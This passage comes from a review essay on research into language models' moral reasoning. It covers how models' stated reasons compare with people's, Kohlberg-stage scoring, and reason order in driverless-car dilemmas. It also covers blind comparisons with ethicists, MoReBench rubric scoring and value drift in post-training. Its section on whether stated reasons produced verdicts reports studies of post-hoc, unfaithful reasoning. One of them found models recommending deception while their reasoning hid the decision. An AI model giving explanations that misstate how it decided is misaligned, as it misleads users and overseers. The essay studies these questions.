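| Principles, duty items | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Main ground, duty items | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Main ground, justice items | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

Machidon and colleagues stress that the overlap in principles between people and models (0.350 on commonsense items) is much lower than the overlap among leading models (0.687). But two people also share few principles. Models differ from people only slightly more than people differ from one another, but they resemble each other much more than people do.

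Models' reasons differ from people's in a consistent direction. On commonsense items, both cite harm most often. After that, the leading models cite respect more often than people do (25.7% of mentions, compared with 18.4%) and cite promise-keeping and truthfulness less. So a person would be more likely to condemn Nina for breaking her promise to her neighbour, and a model for disrespecting him. A long and gracious apology when she cancelled would make her seem less disrespectful, but she would still have broken her promise.

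On duty items, people most often chose "irrelevant" as their main ground (37.9%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. In one item, someone who is supposed to walk the dog soon objects that he walked it yesterday. The annotators labeled this irrelevant, while several models labeled it morally wrong. Machidon and colleagues call this moral overreach. The forced choice probably exaggerates it, though, because a judge could accept both grounds and still have to pick one. The car thief's excuse, for example, is irrelevant and also describes a wrong.

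In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models list what matters in a dilemma. The models' lists covered 81% to 89% of the points that human experts had listed, and small models did about as well as large ones. The gap that Machidon and colleagues found is therefore more likely to concern which grounds models mention than which ones they can identify.

How often a model agreed with people's verdicts didn't predict how similar its reasons were to theirs. Claude and Gemini matched the majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's overall mix of reasons differed considerably more from people's than Claude's did.

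### Scoring reasons on Kohlberg's stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that moral reasoning develops through six stages. People reason from punishment and self-interest at Stages 1 and 2, from others' expectations and rules at Stages 3 and 4, and from social contracts, rights and universal principles at Stages 5 and 6. The stage depends on the reasons a person gives, not the verdict. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. "He shouldn't, because he'd go to prison" belongs to Stage 1, while "he shouldn't, because society depends on people obeying the law" belongs to Stage 4.

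In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the Heinz dilemma and five others, using three kinds of prompt. They then had other models assign each of more than 600 responses to one of Kohlberg's stages of moral development. About 86% of the responses were at Stages 5 and 6. They estimate that about 20% of people are at those stages and half are at Stage 4.

Scale made little difference to the models' average stage. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters averaged 5.22, and DeepSeek R1 with 671 billion averaged 5.33. Two Qwen models had the lowest and highest averages, 5.00 with 32 billion parameters and 6.00 with 235 billion. Across all 13 models, size and stage had a rank correlation of 0.52, and grouping the models by size explained 5% of the variation in scores. Even this small effect is doubtful. Kasat and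 colleagues report both results as significant, but with 13 models the correlation falls just short of significance on a two-sided test, and the grouped analysis treats 234 scores from the same 13 models as independent.

The average stage hardly varied between dilemmas either, ranging from 5.28 for stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. The dilemmas are different questions, so this is not consistency in the sense of the last section. Kasat and colleagues infer that the models produce the same style of moral language whatever the problem. That may be true, but the models' choices did depend on the problem. Nearly all the models broke a rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all followed the rule in a dilemma about a doctor telling the truth.

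For most models, the stated reasoning broadly matched the chosen action. The association between the two was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. In some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, high-stage reasons often accompanied actions that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of Stages 3 and 4. They call this *moral decoupling*, and found the least of it in two large reasoning models. But the same action can follow from reasoning at different stages. In part of their analysis, they treat breaking a rule as the choice that fits Stages 5 and 6. A doctor can also follow the rule and tell a patient the truth out of respect for the patient's autonomy, which is a principled reason too. Some of the apparent mismatches may therefore be coherent.

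Kasat and colleagues suggest that post-training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners without actually reasoning that way, a hypothesis they call *moral ventriloquism*. They compare models with people, assuming that genuine moral reasoning would develop as it does in people and mostly settle at Stage 4. But models learn from text, including a great deal of moral philosophy, so there is little reason to expect them to develop in the same order as children.

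Psychologists also dispute the stages themselves. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg had developed his theory on a sample of boys, and that his scoring favoured arguments from principle over arguments about relationships. Others have challenged her analysis. If she was right, a model's answer about dignity and rights would score higher than one about what a friend needs, even if its reasoning were no better. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the highest stages closely resemble the kind of answer developers reward in post-training. The models that did the scoring had also been through such training.

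The paper's figures are also somewhat inconsistent. The main results put 10% of responses at Stage 4, but the appendix shows such responses from only two of the 13 models, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% overall. The human figures are rough, and the paper attributes some of them to the Moral Machine experiment, which recorded whom people would save but not their reasons. The safest conclusion is that the models mostly used the language of rights and principles, and that small models did so nearly as much as large ones.

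### Reasons before and after the verdict

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, sorted reasons by kind without ranking them. *Consequentialist* reasons appeal to outcomes, such as saving the most lives. *Deontological* reasons appeal to duties, rights or fair treatment, such as the equal worth of everyone involved.

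They wrote 640 driverless-car dilemmas in which the two groups varied in age, gender, fitness, social status and number, and gave them to dozens of models. In one condition, the model reasoned step by step and then chose whom to save. In the other, it chose first and then explained. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each explanation and picked the reasons it contained from a list of eight consequentialist and eight deontological ones, in order of relevance. The first reason counted fully, the second half, the third a third, and so on. With $C$, $D$ and $O$ as the weighted counts of consequentialist, deontological and other reasons, the lean of an explanation is

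$$\frac{C - D}{C + D + O}$$

The lean ranges from −1 for a purely deontological explanation to 1 for a purely consequentialist one. If a model's explanation is mainly about the number of lives but also mentions that everyone counts equally, its lean is (1 − 0.5) / 1.5, or 0.33.

The judge model agreed fairly well with a graduate student who labelled 64 responses by hand, and two other judge models gave almost the same scores. The categories are more open to dispute than the labelling. Samway and colleagues point out, for example, that "Save the vulnerable" counts as deontological but could also be defended by its consequences.

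| | Reasons first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Lean of reasons, all dilemmas | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Dilemmas about age | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Dilemmas about fitness | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Dilemmas about social status | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Dilemmas about gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Larger group saved, where sizes differ (%) | 79 | 64 |

Samway and colleagues summarize their finding by saying that models reason deontologically before giving a verdict and explain it in consequentialist terms afterwards. On average the change is smaller than this summary implies, because the reasons lean slightly towards consequences even when they come before the verdict. But the change goes in the same direction in all four kinds of dilemma.

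The last row shows that models saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first, although they appealed to consequences less. This matters because different verdicts call for different defences. A model that saves one doctor over five criminals may cite the doctor's future contribution to society, which counts as consequentialist, while a model that saves the five may say that all lives are equal, which counts as deontological. Even a model that always reported its reasons accurately could therefore show a shift like this one. Comparing reasons only where the verdict was the same in both conditions would remove this problem. The prompts also differed slightly. The researchers replaced the word "scratchpad" with "reasoning" in the verdict-first condition, because models kept reasoning first when the prompt contained "scratchpad".

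The reasons given by more capable models, as measured by MMLU, depended more on whether the groups in a dilemma were equal in size. As capability rose, reasons became more deontological when the groups were equal (a correlation of −0.63) and more consequentialist when they were unequal (0.43). These trends nearly cancel out, so capability has no significant correlation with the kind of reason given across all dilemmas. In 13 of 16 model families, larger models tended to give more deontological reasons than smaller ones, but across families the number of parameters had almost no correlation with the kind of reason given (−0.06). Capable models may be converging on a common rule about which kind of reason suits which case, though Samway and colleagues didn't measure how often two models gave the same reason for the same dilemma.

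### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdicts

In all three studies, the reasons a model states may not be the ones that produced its verdict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls reasoning "post-hoc" when the model's answer is fixed before it starts writing the reasoning out. The paper describes an earlier test for this, in which researchers planted a mistake in the written reasoning. If the model still gives the correct answer, the written reasoning did not determine it.

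In Samway and colleagues' verdict-first condition, the model wrote its explanation after its verdict, so the explanation can't have caused the verdict and at best describes what did. Machidon and colleagues' answer format also put the verdict before the rationale, and they say that their rationales are not evidence of a model's internal reasoning. The same doubt applies to their annotators, because people can also reach a verdict first and find a principle for it afterwards.

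Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also be uninformative. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would lose you a raise. The researchers cut off a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's reasoning before it revealed the decision and had another model predict what Gemma would recommend. The predictions were right for about 97% of the honest recommendations but only about 53% of the deceptive ones. Much of the reasoning read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

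The reasoning was more informative than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the second figure as no better than chance. The predicting model guessed "deceptive" for 53% of the deceptive cases and only 3% of the honest ones, so in a sample with equal numbers of each, a guess of "deceptive" is right about 95% of the time. The reasoning revealed the decision in roughly half the deceptive cases.

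*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that the abstract principles models state conflict with their judgments of concrete cases, and that models adapt their justifications to who seems to be asking.

Researchers can test which reasons affect a verdict by changing the facts and seeing whether the verdict changes. For example, they can replace the stolen car with a borrowed one. Schröder and colleagues reworded a scenario to change whether the convicted prisoners in it were innocent, and GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly changed. The prisoners' innocence therefore can't have affected the rating much, whatever reason the model might have given.

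Another approach is to intervene inside the model. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that end in "is morally" and tests individual attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. It copies a head's output from one prompt in a pair into the model's run on the other. In each of 14 models, copying the output of some heads changed the moral answer. This method identifies a cause of the answer without relying on the model's description of itself, but such a head might be responding to a cue word such as "stealing" rather than to what makes the act wrong.

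If the reasons given are often not the ones that produced the judgment, Machidon and colleagues' results can't show that models and people judge on different grounds, but they still describe what users read. Someone who asks three leading models why an act was wrong will get more similar answers than someone who asks three people, and those answers will mention promises less. Kasat and colleagues' finding that small and large models sound equally principled also holds, so the stage of a model's language is a poor measure of whether moral reasoning improves with scale.

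Samway and colleagues' result is the least vulnerable to doubts about whether written reasons are reliable, because they changed the order of reasoning and verdict. Models saved the larger group in 79% of cases when asked for reasons first, compared with 64% when asked for the verdict first. Unless the small difference in wording was responsible, writing out reasons affects verdicts, even if the written reasons don't reliably show how. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that models recommended honesty more often after reasoning, though their reasoning often didn't show which way they would decide.

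## Rating model advice against ethicists and expert standards

A model's stated reasons may be good even if they didn't produce its verdict, and good reasons are much of what someone wants from moral advice. Some researchers test the quality of these reasons by having people compare a model's advice with a person's without telling them which is which. Others check the advice against a list of points that experts think it should cover. Neither method directly measures any of the four kinds of convergence. But if larger models track moral truth better, their advice should also improve with scale, and these studies should show that improvement.

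### GPT-4 against philosophy students

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used ten short stories about transgressions. Half described moral wrongs, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and half described acts that only broke conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong, and trained raters picked the best answer to each story. The researchers also asked GPT-4 the same question and kept its first answer.

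A representative sample of 299 American adults read the ten pairs of answers side by side, and the researchers included 286 of them in the analysis. For each pair, participants answered ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more, and could say "no preference". They didn't know that a computer had written half the answers, and only seven guessed it when later asked who the writers were.

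Participants preferred GPT-4 on seven of the ten qualities. They chose its answer over the student's on about 3.0 more of the ten pairs for intelligence, 2.1 more for agreement and 1.2 more for virtue. A participant who agreed with GPT-4 on five pairs, the student on three and neither on two would have a difference of two. There was no difference in compassion. Aharoni and colleagues report a large overall effect (r = 0.64), but this statistic reflects how reliably participants favoured GPT-4, so it would also have been large if nearly everyone had favoured it only slightly.

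The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair, and 80% of participants identified the computer's answer more than half the time. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized the computer's answers by their higher quality.

### Comparisons with professional advisers

Professional advisers are harder to beat than students. In *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 participants one question with the columnist's reply and ChatGPT's. Participants found ChatGPT's reply more balanced, complete and empathetic.

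In 2025, Danica Dillion, whose team had found the 0.95 correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's, published a comparison of GPT-4o's moral advice with Kwame Anthony Appiah's. Appiah is a professor of philosophy and law at New York University who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The results given here come from The Decoder's article *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, which is based on the preprint. In a first study, 501 adults rated GPT-3.5's moral explanations as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of ordinary people. In a second, 900 people rated advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

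*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) also includes expert ratings, from a 2023 pilot study that compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's on 20 dilemmas. Terwiesch and Meincke first described the pilot in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (2023). The raters were 100 members of the public, 69 business students at the Wharton School, and 17 experts, mostly academics with some clergy. They didn't know who had written each piece of advice. Some rated single pieces from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful), while others saw both and chose the more useful one.

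The ratings were practically the same. GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48 (d = 0.08), though only six experts rated single answers. When participants had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time: 59.6% among the public, 51.3% among the students and 55.5% among the experts. The figure for experts is very uncertain because only 11 of them made such choices. Its confidence interval, converted from the odds given in the paper, runs from about 34% to 75%, so it is compatible with a clear preference for either adviser.

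The second study tested whether knowing the source matters. Its 642 participants, all from the public, fell into three groups:

- The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases.
- The second group read both pieces of advice with the source labelled, and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases.
- The third group read the same advice without labels and favoured the AI's in 53.7% of cases.

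Telling people the source lowered the model's share by about seven percentage points. The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret because the first group chose an adviser and the second chose a piece of advice. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the jump.

The 53.7% is also weaker evidence for the model than the pilot's 59.6%. How often people preferred the AI's advice varied considerably between dilemmas. Treating the 20 dilemmas as a sample of the questions people might ask gives a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so the range includes an even split.

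*A moral Turing test* (August 2026) reports on older models. Participants read yes-or-no judgments about moral dilemmas, with justifications by 30 people or by two versions of GPT-3.5. They identified the source more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and overall they did not agree more with either source.

| Study | Model | Opponent | Raters | Result with the source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
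| Howe and colleagues | ChatGPT | Advice columnists | 404 participants | Model rated higher |
| Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | Best of 68 students | 286 US adults | Model preferred on seven of ten qualities |
| Dillion and colleagues (2025), first study | GPT-3.5 | Ordinary people | 501 adults | Model rated slightly higher |
| Dillion and colleagues (2025), second study | GPT-4o | Appiah | 900 participants | Model rated slightly higher, except on nuance |
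| Meincke and colleagues, first study | GPT-4 | Appiah | 100 public, 69 students, 17 experts | Equal ratings; 57% chose the model |
| Meincke and colleagues, second study | GPT-4 | Appiah | 212 members of the public | 53.7% chose the model |
| *A moral Turing test* | GPT-3.5 (two versions) | 30 people | 153 participants | No overall preference |

These studies can't show an effect of scale because each tested only one or two models. GPT-3.5 was rated level with or slightly above ordinary people and GPT-4o slightly above a professional ethicist, but this apparent improvement can't be attributed to scale because the dilemmas, raters and questions also changed. Researchers would need to put several sizes of one model family through the same blind comparison.

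### Why people might prefer the model's advice

All these studies measure how good the advice seems to readers, who may prefer advice for reasons unrelated to whether it is sound.

Length is one such reason, because a longer answer has room for another argument. Aharoni and colleagues told GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters because its first answers were much longer than the students', but its answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'.

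The writing style may matter more. The students wrote in plain and sometimes careless English, while GPT-4 wrote of the robbery victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the model's advantage to style. Aharoni and colleagues had corrected grammar on both sides and removed phrases such as "in my opinion", but they accept that word choice and length could have affected the results. Meincke and colleagues went further and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. This should have reduced differences in tone, though they say their participants still judged the substance and the writing together. Having a third person rewrite both pieces of advice in the same neutral prose would be a stricter control.

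GPT-4o may also have seen Appiah's advice on the dilemmas in the test, since, as Meincke and colleagues point out, some of the columns that Dillion and colleagues used may have appeared before its training data ended. Meincke and colleagues avoided this by using only columns published after GPT-4's release in March 2023. That rules out copying a particular answer, but not learning how Appiah argues from his earlier columns and books, though a human student of his would do the same.

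Finally, most of the raters were lay people, who might miss a subtle mistake. The main control for this is the Wharton panel, which is small. Snoswell and colleagues also cite an earlier expert panel, by Balas and colleagues (2024), which evaluated GPT-4 on only eight short medical ethics cases.

Some evidence suggests that readers want more than a pleasant tone. On four of the Wharton dilemmas, people who had read the AI's advice chose the AI less often than people who had read no advice. These dilemmas were relatively unemotional, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear. Appiah gave clear instructions, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

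### Whether compelling advice is sound

Maier, a co-author of the study that found omission and yes–no biases in models' advice, said in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that models are good at giving answers that "superficially appear compelling", and that people's slight preference for the models' advice over an expert ethicist's doesn't make it more sound. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be cautious about such studies because the column's questions are so difficult.

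A good reply is that nobody has a way to measure the soundness of moral advice without relying on someone's judgment, and philosophers too assess each other's arguments by reading them. The Wharton experts didn't know who wrote the advice, GPT-4 had imitated the ethicist's style, and it couldn't have read his answers to those dilemmas. If the experts still found the two equally useful, a critic who calls the model's advice unsound should be able to say what the experts missed.

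One answer, based on Maier's own research, is that they saw only one version of each question. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), researchers asked an early ChatGPT, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, in well-phrased though not very deep prose. The researchers then showed the advice to 1,851 Americans and analysed the responses of the 767 who could correctly recall who had advised them and what the advice was. They found that the advice influenced these people's judgments. Someone who read just one of the answers could reasonably have found it useful and well argued, with no way of knowing that a slight rewording of the question could produce the opposite answer.

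The ratings support a claim about single pieces of advice, while the warning is about the adviser, so both can be right. The comparison is also incomplete on the human side, because nobody has tested whether Appiah's advice changes when the same letter is reworded.

The studies' usefulness ratings also don't show how often the model and the ethicist gave the same advice. Suppose Nina asks the column about her promise to drive her neighbour. A reader could give a 5 both to Appiah's reply that she should keep the promise and to GPT-4's reply that she should find another driver and see her friend.

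### How MoReBench scores an answer

Researchers can decide beforehand what good advice should contain, rather than asking for a general impression. The largest attempt is *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas with 23,018 criteria written by experts. In some of the dilemmas, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI system has to act by itself. For example, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

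The researchers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for rating answers, and another reviewed them. Every criterion has a weight, from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically harmful one. The largest group, 39% of the criteria, covers whether the answer identifies what matters in the situation. The rest cover how clearly it reasons, how it weighs considerations against each other, whether it helps the person decide, and whether it avoids harmful or illegal advice.

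An AI judge then reads the answer and decides, criterion by criterion, whether the answer meets it. An answer gets 100 if it makes every desirable point and no harmful one, and 0 if it does the reverse. A formula with these properties is

$$s = 100 \times \frac{W_{\text{made}} + W_{\text{avoided}}}{W_{\text{total}}}$$

where $W_{\text{made}}$ is the total weight of the desirable points that the answer makes, $W_{\text{avoided}}$ is the total weight of the harmful ones that it avoids (ignoring the minus signs), and $W_{\text{total}}$ is the weight of all the criteria together.

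Suppose Nina asks a model whether she may cancel the hospital drive. The model replies that her neighbour is counting on her, weighs this against her friend's one-day visit, and suggests she say her car has broken down. With five invented criteria, the scoring would go as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the neighbour is relying on her | +3 | Yes | 3 |
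| Weighs the friend's visit against the promise | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Suggests finding another driver | +2 | No | 0 |
| Recommends telling the neighbour at once | +1 | No | 0 |
| Recommends lying about the reason | −3 | Yes | 0 |

The answer gets 5 of 11 points, a score of 45. Without the lie, it would get 8 of 11, or 73. A blank answer would score 27, since it contains no bad advice. In the real rubrics, the harmful points carry about a tenth of the total weight, so a blank answer would score about 10 by this formula.

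By design, none of the criteria in the example specifies whether Nina should go to the hospital. To check that the real rubrics don't favour one conclusion, the researchers had two groups of experts write careful arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sides' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. The researchers could also use the rubrics to distinguish arguments that experts had written to be good, middling or poor.

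The AI judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is less reliable than one would like. Human experts agreed fairly well with each other about whether answers met the criteria (a kappa of 0.75). In the group of answers where the judge did worst, it scored about 76 out of 100 for accuracy against human decisions, with "yes" and "no" weighted equally. GPT-5 did only slightly better and cost 80 times as much.

Length affects these scores too, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The researchers therefore also report a corrected score, which is the original multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the model's average answer length in characters. This correction is severe and could easily reverse a ranking. For example, a model that scores 70 with answers averaging 2,000 characters would drop to 35, below a model that scores 50 with answers averaging 1,000 characters, whose score would stay the same.

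### Whether the scores rise with scale

*MoReBench* reports that model size does not predict these scores as scaling laws would suggest, and that existing tests of mathematics, code and scientific reasoning do not predict them either. If moral reasoning were simply general reasoning applied to moral questions, one would expect models that are better at mathematics to score higher.

But the comparison could hide an effect of scale. The main scores are for the models' written reasoning, not their final answers. Developers of open models release that reasoning in full, while developers of closed ones, such as OpenAI's GPT series, generally release only a summary. The researchers note that the two are not strictly comparable. A summary may leave out points the model considered, and many of the most capable models are closed.

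Zhu and Lazar scored models' open-ended answers on 100 of the same dilemmas and included much weaker models.

| Model | Score for open-ended answers | Share of experts' points in the model's own list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
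| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |

The three leading models average 70 and the four small ones 55. Neither group shows much sign of a trend, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama scores slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter one. This would fit *MoReBench*'s result if scores improve mainly between weak models and capable ones, as consistency seemed to. The groups also differ in age, post-training and probably answer length, so the 15-point gap doesn't measure the effect of size.

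The last column shows the individual results behind the earlier finding that small models do about as well as large ones when asked to list what matters in a dilemma. Zhu and Lazar conclude that small models know most of what matters but are worse at organising it into an answer. That may be right, but the test may also be too easy. The first version of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covers more of the experts' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A list of headings that suit any dilemma, such as "considers everyone affected", might match many criteria without showing any grasp of the case. Researchers could check this by scoring each model's list against the criteria for a different dilemma. If the lists still matched well, they would be mostly generic.

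### How far the expert standard can be trusted

Zhu and Lazar mainly criticize the experts' rubrics. They argue that 44% of the rubrics break *MoReBench*'s own requirement of generality, and that rewriting them to comply raises models' scores by 18.4 points on average. This is more than the difference between the leading and the small models in the table. Wording also affected the judge's decisions. When a human criterion and a model's criterion made the same moral point about the same answer, the judge was less likely to count the human one as met.

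Models also listed relevant points that the experts had left out. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the experts', a ratio of 2.26. They had chosen the dilemmas that seemed to have the most points unique to the experts, which should have favoured the experts.

The ratio is less convincing because GPT-5.4 helped judge which items were unique and also had by far the best ratio, at 4.44, with Claude Opus 4.6 next at 2.88. An item counted as unique only if it passed both a text-similarity test and GPT-5.4's review. GPT-5.4 may simply have written longer or more varied lists, but a judge from another model family would have been a better choice. In any case, a longer list isn't better advice, and Zhu and Lazar themselves say that moral reasoning isn't a matter of listing as many considerations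 as possible.

An expert rubric is therefore an improvement on a general impression, because anyone can inspect it and dispute it line by line. It is still a human baseline of a kind, with one expert's choices at its core and a second expert's corrections. (Whether experts' approval is a sign of moral truth is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### Judging reasoning and steerability instead of verdicts

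Snoswell and colleagues argue that researchers should mostly stop asking whether models give the right verdict. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, all but one tested verdicts and 52 compared models' judgments with some reference standard. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and none tested whether the reasons a model gave were the basis of its verdict.

Some argue that most complicated moral questions have no single correct answer to score against, because reasonable people can disagree about them. Using the majority view doesn't solve this, because majorities can contradict themselves even if no individual does. Suppose three people agree that Nina acted wrongly if and only if her promise still bound her and nothing outweighed it. One believes both conditions were met, another believes only the first was, and the third believes only the second was. A majority then accepts each condition,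 but a majority also denies that Nina acted wrongly.

| | Did the promise still bind her? | Was there nothing to outweigh it? | Did she act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cem | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but most people say that the promise bound her, most say that nothing outweighed it, and most say that she did nothing wrong. A model that matched the majority on all three questions would agree perfectly with people, but its answers would contradict one another.

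Snoswell and colleagues propose that models should be reasonable, as people in a pluralistic society expect each other to be. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, and treats similar cases alike, and any mistakes it makes are understandable. Others can then predict its responses and cooperate with it, even if they disagree with its conclusions.

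They add *steerability*, the ability to adjust a model's moral outlook with instructions during use, within the limits of common sense. For example, a religious hospice and a secular one might want the same model to reason about sedation from different starting points, but both could expect it to refuse to help deceive a patient. Only 13 of the surveyed papers tested anything like this.

Steerable and unreliable models can look alike because both give different verdicts at different times. But a steerable model should change its advice only when the user's stated values change, whereas ChatGPT's advice on sacrificing one life changed with the wording. It is harder to settle who decides what counts as reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the surveyed papers had properly tested whether verdicts fall within an acceptable range, and any such test requires someone to set that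 range.

The proposal also changes what convergence would mean. If users can and should steer models towards different outlooks, then identical verdicts under a neutral prompt show only that the models have similar defaults, and growing agreement would not by itself be progress. Researchers would want models to agree on which reasons matter and which verdicts are unacceptable, but to let users steer them among the remaining verdicts.

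*MoReBench* includes a first test of this flexibility, with 150 scenarios in which a model must reason within one of five moral theories. Models favored some of them, particularly Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges each act by the happiness it produces, and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty. The researchers suggest this may be a side effect of popular training methods.

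## Tracing moral judgments to training data and post-training

Popular training methods may explain why models favour Bentham's and Kant's theories, but comparing finished models can't confirm this, because models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. *MoCa* (2023) reported that larger models, and models post-trained on people's ratings, agreed more with people about stories involving blame and causation. If developers post-train their large models more thoroughly, post-training may explain both findings. Samway and colleagues found that smaller models in a family tended to give more consequentialist reasons, but they note that this may be because developers put less safety training into them.

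Comparing developers has the same problem. The five models Madur tested had quite different post-training. For example, Anthropic trained Claude partly on written principles, while DeepSeek rewarded answers that a program can check. Madur thinks such differences plausibly affect moral preferences but doesn't attribute any model's verdicts to them. Kirgis can't tell whether models cluster by developer because of pretraining or post-training. A better design changes one thing, such as the post-training data or the language of the question, and keeps the rest the same.

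### Following one base model through post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained four base models, two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and saved copies along the way. Each copy answered 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, across 11 topics. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed, and its labels matched the researchers' on 92% of a sample of 100. The *drift* in a stance is its share of the answers at the end of a training stage minus its share at the start.

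Their post-training had two stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example replies. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of replies in which one is labeled as better.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. When the researchers trained the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. The share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and replies, neutral answers rose by only one point and supportive ones by 15. The models had picked up the leanings of the two datasets, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow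 instructions, not to give them values.

The two versions of Llama had the same size and pretraining, and fine-tuning didn't lower the models' scores on general tests such as MMLU. The difference in their stances therefore came from the post-training data.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training with standard datasets changes a model's values little. Their results support this better for some topics than for others. The table shows how many percentage points the share of supportive answers changed under each of three preference-training algorithms.

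| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Immigration | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Climate change | 20 | 1 | 27 |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised support for immigration by only 15 points, so a rise of 27 isn't small. Still, the researchers have a good explanation for why the changes weren't larger. In standard datasets, the better and worse replies differ mostly in style and length, rarely in the position they take. So they generated a supportive and a critical reply to each of 9,453 prompts and made two versions of the dataset, one marking the supportive reply as better and the other marking the critical one. On immigration, training on the first version increased support by 53 points with DPO and 15 with SimPO, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalizes a model for moving away from where it started, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

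These questions are mostly political, and a neutral answer may be a way of declining to judge. Samway and colleagues made a similar comparison on moral dilemmas, giving their driverless-car cases to four models after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO. All four saved the larger group more often after DPO. The rate rose from 80% to 88% for Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, and from 50% to 62% for the 3-billion-parameter Instella. The stated reasons of the three larger models shifted towards duties, while Instella's shifted towards consequences.

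Asking base models directly is unreliable, so *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared only post-trained versions of the open model OLMo 3, some tuned to follow instructions and others to reason. The versions differed in how they balanced what is right against what people would actually do, but not uniformly. The comparison doesn't show what the base models would have chosen.

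### How a lean in the data becomes a larger lean in the answers

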